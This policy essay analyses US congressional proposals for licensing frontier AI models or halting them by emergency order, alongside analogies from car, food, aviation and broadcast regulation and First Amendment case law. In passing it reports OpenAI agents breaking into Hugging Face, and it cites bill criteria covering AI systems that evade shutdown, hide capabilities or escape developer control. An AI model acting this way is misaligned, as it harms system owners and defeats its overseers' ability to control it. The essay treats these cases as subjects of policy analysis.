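Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework in September 2023. They wanted an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment and reporting of harmful incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The proposal, which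 remains a framework, does not set a deadline for decisions or spell out a procedure for suspension. But because the duties continue after a license is issued, a regulator would need some way to withdraw it from a company that stopped performing them.

Their later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is more modest. It would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a program to test advanced models for dangerous behavior. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers could deploy a model only if they complied with the program. Violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*.

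A developer complies by taking part and handing over information, so it could apparently still release a model that had alarming results. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers or their systems, but called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That may be right, because the department would also have to send Congress detailed recommendations on federal oversight every year. For now, the bill would give officials much better evidence about a model but no new way to act on it. The senators introduced it on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter listed no further action as of June 2026. A draft from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn includes an evaluation program with the same name.

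The American AI Security Act would go further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, MeriTalk reported. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it, or before deploying it after a substantial modification. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend once by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the regulations.

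During that time, the developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. A drug trial can also go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond in time, but the FDA can still stop it later. MeriTalk describes no such power under Gottheimer's bill, so a missed deadline would seem to settle the matter unless the developer substantially modifies the model. Gottheimer has said the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation," according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

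A deadline with automatic release also makes the rule depend on whether the agency has enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this criticism of a proposal OpenAI published in June 2026. OpenAI proposed a mandatory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The Center could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation was late. The Institute concluded that the requirement would have real force only if the Center had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. In 2023, OpenAI went further and openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

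Senator Warner, a Democrat, has introduced two bills that also center on access. Under the first, from July 2026, developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A developer that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. At that minimum, a year of violations would cost $36.5 million, which a leading developer could easily afford, so the fine would deter a large company much less than suspending its license would.

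PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* identifies the second bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Warner introduced with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. The September bill involves an AI Safety Board and 45 days of government access to a model. The longer period would allow more thorough testing than Warner's earlier bill, but access alone does not create a permission that officials can suspend.

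Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would create the most complete license of the group. She released it on October 1, 2026, as a framework modeled on the oversight of national banks, but has not yet introduced it as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the terms. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a smaller one would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Separately, a high-risk system would have to prove safe in an isolated government testing facility and receive federal approval before release.

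Many of the charter's conditions have little to do with dangerous models. A company could not own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, for example, and its board would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework, arguing that AI companies should have to accept public conditions, as banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants already do. But the framework doesn't define an "AI company", so nobody can yet tell which businesses would need a charter.

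Congress has let companies' federal charters lapse before. The first Bank of the United States lost its charter in 1811, and the second in 1836, after President Jackson vetoed a renewal. Refusing renewal can close even a very large institution, but it is far too slow for an emergency. Jayapal would also require companies to maintain a shutdown mechanism that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order, so her framework combines a license with a separate power to halt.

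Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses in September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development. Sanders's office says the pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

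The pause resembles the general prohibition that underlies aircraft, drug and reactor licensing. If the agency never wrote its rules, development could not lawfully resume. The review process the agency set up would determine whether developers received individual permissions and whether the agency could suspend those permissions.

No license could lift the ban on superintelligence, so the definition of superintelligence matters. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that a summary of the proposal described systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", among other things. Crowell & Moring's account of the introduced bill lists more specific criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without authorization, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the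 system down. OpenAI's agents arguably showed the second of these abilities when they broke into Hugging Face. If meeting one criterion is enough, the ban might cover some existing models.

The outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on November 19, 2026, would not create a license. Their planned bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as promising "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said that companies should have to show they had "done their homework" before their systems were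 widely used. Her point is close to the main argument for licensing, but her proposed remedy was clear rules and an outside check. The three members are still asking for comments on the text.

Many advocates of strict regulation don't ask for a license either. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, whether internal or external. A license could enforce all these demands, but the groups described them as the minimum for a federal law and didn't specify how to enforce them. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and a draft bill from Anthropic would all provide ways to halt a model without first requiring a license.

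None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto, and President Trump has dismissed industry leaders' calls for a slowdown.

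## The case for halt orders without a license

Congress could also authorize an official to stop a dangerous model without requiring developers to get licenses. Supporters of this approach accept that the government may need to halt some models, but they object to making every developer wait while officials decide which ones. A license requirement can delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and the delay grows if the agency is short of staff. A halt order burdens only the developers that receive one. Lau and colleagues reported that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to have this authority over catastrophically risky models.

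Halt orders also require less scientific knowledge than licensing. Screening every model requires a general test of what makes a model safe, which nobody has written yet, but an agency needs only good evidence that a particular model is dangerous to stop it. US law already treats cars and food in roughly this way.

### Cars and food

A carmaker can sell a new car without the government's approval. It certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some vehicles afterwards. Under section 30118 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, if NHTSA decides a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a standard, it can order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy. NHTSA must first announce an initial decision and let the manufacturer respond.

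Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, partly because the same section requires them to report safety defects they discover. In December 2023, after a NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and repaired them by sending new software to the cars. A developer could change an AI model on its own servers in much the same way. A few months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update had worked.

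A recall order is weaker than a grounding because owners can usually keep driving, and if the manufacturer refuses to comply, the government has to prove the defect in court. In 1983 it sued General Motors to force a recall of 1.1 million 1980-model cars, known as X-cars, because it believed their rear brakes locked too early and caused skids. In 1987, when the cars had been on the road for about eight years, a federal judge ruled that the government had not proved its case. An appeals court agreed the next year.

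Food law comes closer to licensing. Most facilities that make, process, pack or store food for Americans must register with the FDA, but the agency does not have to inspect a plant or judge it safe before it opens. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 lets the FDA suspend a registration if food from the facility has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and the facility either caused the danger or handled the food when it had reason to know of it. Nobody may then ship food from the facility into American commerce. The owner can get an informal hearing within two business days and regain the registration by correcting the problem. The FDA first used this power in November 2012, against Sunland, a peanut butter maker in New Mexico whose products had been linked to 42 salmonella cases.

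A suspendable registration of this kind falls between an ordinary license and no requirement at all. The regulator knows whom to call, and once it suspends the registration, continued operation is unlawful. But the owner doesn't have to prove anything to register, so any plant, safe or dangerous, can open without a wait. If Congress applied the same idea to AI, a developer could file a form and launch its model the same day, and officials could later suspend the registration if they found a serious hazard.

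### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), introduced in July 2026 by US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, includes a weaker registration requirement. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and paying a fee. The bill gives no official the power to suspend the filing. Operating without a filing would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

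The bill places developers in three tiers and adds duties at each one.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Safety framework; annual audit; registration |
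| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Continuing assessment by an evaluator licensed by the government |

Obernolte defended the tiers in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) as a way to focus oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models. But the power to halt covers all three tiers, so it could apply to a small company that has no auditor or evaluator. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better methods let someone train a dangerous model with computation below the threshold, the halt power would not cover it until Congress changed the law.

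The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in California's law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and in the incident the model must either help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, itself carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

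The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be some way off. A model that could already help a novice build a biological weapon might therefore qualify, even if officials knew of nobody trying to build one. A developer would probably argue that "imminent" means harm is about to happen, and the usefulness of the power could depend on whether that argument succeeds.

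The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would ordinarily get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing that the danger was too close to wait. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. An officer chosen by the Secretary could conduct the hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The NRC's rule on immediately effective orders uses the same phrase.

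To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is in force. The final order requires a full written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift any order once the developer meets the conditions stated in the order or the imminent risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift one.

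An order could restrict a model without stopping it completely. The Secretary could cut off certain users, ban certain uses, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards, much as the FAA writes conditions into a certificate.

The federal district court in Washington, DC would hear all challenges to these orders, and filing a challenge would not pause an order. Except on constitutional claims, the court could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, so a developer might lose its model for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge asks whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence and does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.

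Each violation of an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A violation that continued for a year could cost $3.65 billion, a thousand times the penalty for failing to register. Anyone who willfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an official who tried another route. This would make the export-control action of June 2026 harder to repeat, although the Commerce Department might argue that an export restriction rests on a different ground.

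The July version would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* identifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. The ban also covers any state rule that concerns catastrophic risk and makes registration or "other approval" a condition of releasing a model, so a state could not create its own license for frontier models on that ground.

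Trahan has since changed course on state laws. On November 19 she released a summary of a revised bill that would keep state laws offering stronger protection than the federal one, but she had not published the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues relayed a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

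### The competing proposals

An order to stop a model is useful only if the developer can stop it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

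Lieu's bill would allow an order after much less harm than Obernolte and Trahan's would. Its possible triggers include ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, a loss of control, and attempts by an AI to hide its capabilities or evade a shutdown, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, a news article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

But the bill covers fewer systems. Broadband Breakfast reported that a system must have cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices, and that a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If officials applied the revenue test to each model separately, a new model would be exempt in its first months on the market, when nobody knows much about how it behaves. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered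 to third parties, so it might miss another incident like the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by covering development and internal use.

In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have a judge decide whether to halt a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, officials could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, caused by a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. Commerce officials could not suspend the model themselves and would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC. The draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model on its own.

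Anthropic has an obvious interest in that arrangement, since the Commerce Department halted two of its models in June without going to a judge first. There is also a principled case for it, because a halt can do great harm to a developer and its customers, and a judge has less reason than a political appointee to punish a company or favor its rivals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

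Anthropic's position may be changing. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an outline that leans toward requiring prior permission, which the October draft avoids.

According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a Senate draft on catastrophic AI risks, first reported in September, comes from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune is the majority leader, but Republicans lose control of the Senate in January, so the draft's future may depend more on Klobuchar.

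### A dangerous capability on day 0

Suppose that on day 0 an outside researcher shows the Commerce Department that a released model can break into hospital networks and disable them without human direction. The developer runs the model on its own servers. The table compares what officials would have to do under the FRONTIER Act, under Anthropic's draft, and under a license that an agency could suspend on the terms the FAA used for the DC-10.

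| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Suspendable license |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must know | That training used more than 10^26 operations, and what the model can do | That the draft covers the model, and what the model can do | What the license requires, and why the model may fall short |
| What they must find | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a full finding | A foreseeable and imminent danger on a similar scale | Reason to believe that the model may not meet the requirements |
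| Whom they must persuade | A hearing officer or the Secretary, if the developer asks for a hearing; later a judge, if it sues | A judge, before the halt | An appeals body, if the developer appeals |
| When the model must stop | When the developer receives the order, possibly on day 0 | When the judge orders it | When the suspension takes effect, possibly on day 0 |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the hard part for the Secretary is issuing a final order before the provisional order that stopped the model lapses. If the developer waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing, the Secretary has until day 40 to decide, which leaves five days before the provisional order lapses on day 45. If the developer asks on day 1 and gets a decision on day 31, the deadline for the final order moves up to day 38. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the model can return, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional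 order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

By then officials have to show a foreseeable and material risk that one incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Proof that the model can enter a hospital network is not enough. Officials would have to estimate how many hospitals the model could disable at once and what would happen to their patients. The developer might say that it had added a filter to block such attacks, and officials would then have to test the filter. If they showed the risk and issued a final order on day 40, they would need a new finding by day 130.

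Anthropic's draft would require much of this work before the halt. Courts can grant temporary orders within days, and a judge might grant one here if shown a convincing demonstration. But the model would keep running until the judge ruled, and officials who could not yet estimate the number of casualties might not get the order.

The model could stop on day 0 under either a suspendable license or the FRONTIER Act. The larger difference would come on day 45 if doubts remained. The model would then go back into service under the FRONTIER Act, whereas a suspended license could keep it out of service, just as the DC-10 stayed grounded while doubts continued.

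That difference doesn't depend entirely on having a license. Congress could pass a halt statute that lets officials act on reasonable suspicion and makes the developer show that the model is safe before restarting it. It could also create a license that an agency could suspend only for an imminent catastrophic risk, which would leave officials with nearly the same task as under the FRONTIER Act. The legal ground for a halt and who bears the burden of proof probably matter more than whether the statute calls the permission a license.

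### Whether the government would have the evidence

The main weakness of halting models without licensing them is that the government may not be able to make the finding the law requires. The developer has the model, the test results and the records of how people use it. A license applicant has to hand over much of this information before starting. A government with only a halt power might have to start its research with none of it. The X-car case shows that a regulator can spend years collecting evidence and still fail to prove a defect.

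Obernolte and Trahan answer this objection with reporting duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. Their June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Large developers would undergo annual audits and send the department regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The largest would also have to give a licensed evaluator access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. If an evaluator determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours.

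The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *AI Framework FAQ* (2026) argued, in support of the June draft, that private evaluators would be more agile than a federal regulator. Evaluators would also have a strong reason to point out problems, because the department would have to revoke an evaluator's license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the developer chooses its evaluator, and an evaluator known for referring clients to the Secretary might struggle to attract new clients.

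These duties would probably supply much of the evidence that a license application would, but only after some delay. The emergency power has no separate starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. The department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and write the rules for evaluators. Once it licensed the first suitable evaluator, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. The Secretary could therefore have the power to halt models for well over a year before any developer had to hire an evaluator.

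The department would also need people who can understand the reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary who would write the rules and license the evaluators. The bill's only funding for this work is fees to cover the cost of registration.

The bill would let any member of the public, presumably including an employee, report a critical safety incident confidentially, but it creates no similar channel for other violations and no protection against retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation was therefore partly right to complain that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

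Even with better evidence, officials would have limited power to act on what they learned. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, including the theft of model weights and a loss of control, can occur before anyone is hurt. The Secretary would learn of them within days but could halt the model only if the risk was both catastrophic and imminent. If an evaluator found a developer's safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent danger, the developer would have to describe its planned response, and the evaluator would give an opinion on whether it was enough. The bill does not require the developer to adopt the evaluator's fix, although later regulations might. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent evaluation of AI and supports the bill, wants Congress to let the government push companies to fix inadequate safeguards early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent."

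## The case against both powers

Many opponents of licensing and halt orders accept that frontier models can be dangerous. They argue that officials would use either power badly or that the Constitution forbids it. They would rather rely on lawsuits, narrower laws and developers. Some objections apply mainly to licensing, but the fear of favoritism applies at least as much to halt orders.

### Protecting incumbents

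A licensing agency can come to serve the companies it licenses, which economists call regulatory capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, and it admitted no new major airline from 1938 to 1978.

In June 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted a similar result for AI in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of applications would then share the same security flaws, and the licensed companies could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, added that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford approval much more easily than a startup can.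 He was not surprised that Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023.

Congress could limit this problem by exempting smaller developers. A company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can probably afford a review. Congress could also forbid the agency to consider competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board considered whether the public needed another airline, whereas the FAA considers whether an aircraft is safe. Large developers could still steer the agency toward tests that suit their own methods, so some risk of capture would remain. But the leading companies have mostly asked for rules weaker than licensing this year. OpenAI's June proposal would not let officials block a release, and Anthropic's October draft would require them to go to a judge to block one. Halt orders largely avoid the problem, since a startup that never receives one pays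 nothing.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought licensing would be unenforceable, because malicious developers would ignore it and training keeps getting cheaper. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. This is hard to reconcile with their first objection, that licensing would keep competitors out, since a rule nobody can enforce won't exclude many. Both objections could be true if honest startups gave up while malicious developers carried on. Falling costs give good reason to doubt that a license could keep an existing capability scarce for long. They matter less if the aim is to control the few companies at the frontier, whose training runs need data centers that are hard to hide.

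### Approving a model without a safety test

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues found that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all suffer from a lack of technical consensus about what standards to apply. Lyons contrasts drugs, whose risks researchers can measure, with language models, which can receive an almost infinite range of requests. If developers can't predict or eliminate their own models' mistakes, he doubts that a government program could certify a model as safe, though people might trust the certificate anyway.

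A general-purpose model also has no fixed use to approve. The FDA can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because it knows what the patient stands to gain. An agency reviewing a frontier model would have to weigh every use at once, from drafting letters to finding flaws in software. Opponents conclude that regulators should supervise particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, rather than the underlying model.

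These are strong arguments against a license that claims to certify safety. Carpenter and Ezell raised similar doubts, although they left room for approval once testing improves. But an agency could test for a short list of dangerous capabilities without deciding whether a model is safe in general. A model that can disable a hospital network is dangerous whatever its intended use. The agency could also check whether a developer guards its weights and reports incidents. Such a license would guarantee only minimum precautions, and a halt order doesn't require a general test of safety.

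Guha and colleagues also object that a rule may target the wrong thing. They recall the alarm over amateur biologists in 2010, which faded when the predicted disasters failed to arrive. In an appendix, they find that ChatGPT and Wikipedia offered substantially similar help to someone trying to start a pandemic. If that is right, controlling laboratories and raw materials might do more good than controlling models. But the comparison used 2023 models, and the argument doesn't carry over well to hacking, which needs no laboratory. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public after finding that it could identify and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy.

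### Delay

The FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), while AI developers often produce a new model within months. Opponents say a slow review could make the public less safe as well as hold back business. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them, and they need it before attackers get a similar one.

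The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument after the Commerce Department halted two Anthropic models in June. It quoted a cybersecurity researcher who thought the order had hurt the country's own defenders. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models internally. Extra barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and would prolong the period when only the developer had access to the model.

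The aircraft comparison exaggerates the likely delay. The access periods in this year's main bills run from 21 to 60 days, although an agency with too few staff might press Congress for longer ones. Defenders also do not have to wait for a public release. Anthropic gave companies such as Amazon and Google early access to Mythos so they could strengthen their security, and a license could allow similar early access. Toner's objection is a good reason to cover internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does.

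A halt can be worse for defenders than a delayed release, because they may already depend on the model. A partial order would reduce the harm only if the developer could tell defenders apart from other users.

### Favoritism

Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk. R Street argues that the June order was another selective action against a disfavored firm, because the reported method of bypassing the models' safeguards also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. That doesn't prove retaliation, since officials may have thought Anthropic's models more dangerous. But Commerce had published no criteria, so outsiders could not check its reasons. R Street also warns that any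 future administration could use the same tool against a company it found inconvenient.

Broadcasting shows that a license can serve the same purpose. In 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered ABC to apply early to renew the licenses of its eight television stations, which were due between 2028 and 2031. The FCC said it was investigating possible employment discrimination. On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review, finding that ABC would probably succeed in showing the review was retaliatory, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licenses.

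The ruling shows that a court can restrain a vindictive licensing agency, but it came late. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reported that, according to ABC's lawyers, the network had already changed its programs under pressure. *The View*, for example, stopped hosting political candidates in the months before the election. An AI developer has even more reason to give in quickly, because a model kept off the market for months while a judge decides may be out of date when it returns.

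Doing without both powers would not solve this problem, because the government can already pressure companies in other ways. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed but considers the present informal system worse in some respects, since a formal one would at least require public reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to define the risks that justify intervention and to limit the regulators' power. Shortly before the June order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that, without an orderly process, a White House under intense pressure would improvise a response to an AI-driven cyberattack and probably overreach.

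The risk of favoritism is therefore a better argument for published criteria, written findings and fast court review than against a statute. An opponent of both powers would also have to persuade Congress to restrict the older ones.

### What the opponents would do instead

Lyons prefers to let companies police themselves and let injured people sue. He points out that Anthropic held back Mythos without any government order. Lawsuits would punish companies that were less careful, and the results would gradually show which designs cause harm. He admits this would be "slower and messier" than licensing.

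Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful before release, but it can do little to stop harm already in progress. A victim can ask a judge for an injunction, but must first find a legal claim that fits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of her son that February. In May 2025, 15 months after the death, a federal judge in Florida ruled that most of her claims could go forward. Damages also can't exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, which weakens deterrence for the largest disasters.

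According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, AI companies tell legislators that general laws already cover them, then argue in court that those laws were not written for AI. Congress could address this problem with a liability statute written for AI. It could also combine liability with licensing, as it did for nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to have both a license and insurance.

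Rules on use work best against harms that legislators can describe in advance. Minnesota banned technology that creates fake nude images of people. A state can enforce such a ban against a service that is still operating, and police can arrest a person who uses a model to commit a crime. Neither measure helps much against an attack that no person directed.

Voluntary testing can find a flaw before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein noted that the Commerce Department has agreements with developers to test models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Once harm begins, a developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can force the developer to act. It may be reluctant to do so when the model earns a lot of money or the evidence is disputed.

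Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief based on work by Guha and colleagues, warns that a single AI "super-regulator" would duplicate or conflict with existing agencies. It recommends adverse-event reporting and outside audits under government oversight. Like the state disclosure laws, these measures would inform officials without letting them stop a model.

### What courts have held about code and speech

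Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech in advance or require the government's permission for it. If publishing a model's weights or offering its answers counts as speech, requiring a license to do so is a prior restraint. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government treated it as a weapon that needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The panel expressed no opinion on object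 code, the form that a machine runs. The decision binds no court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back to the trial court without striking down the export rules. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that the program was partly speech but found that the order targeted what the program did.

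Trial courts have begun to hear cases about AI itself. The judge in Garcia's case declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that in September 2026 another federal judge refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban, finding that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favor. The judge relied partly on the company's delay of almost three months in suing, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized. Neither decision settles the question for frontier models.

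In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cinemas submit films to a censorship board. It held that a censor who wants to block a film must promptly go to court and prove that the law does not protect it, and can delay the film only briefly in the meantime. Later decisions relaxed these requirements for some speech licenses. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a permit system that ignores the content of speech does not need the *Freedman* procedures, but it still needs standards clear enough for a court to enforce.

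If *Freedman* applied in full to AI, licensing would be much less attractive, because the government would have to prove its case and could not keep a model out of use during a long appeal.

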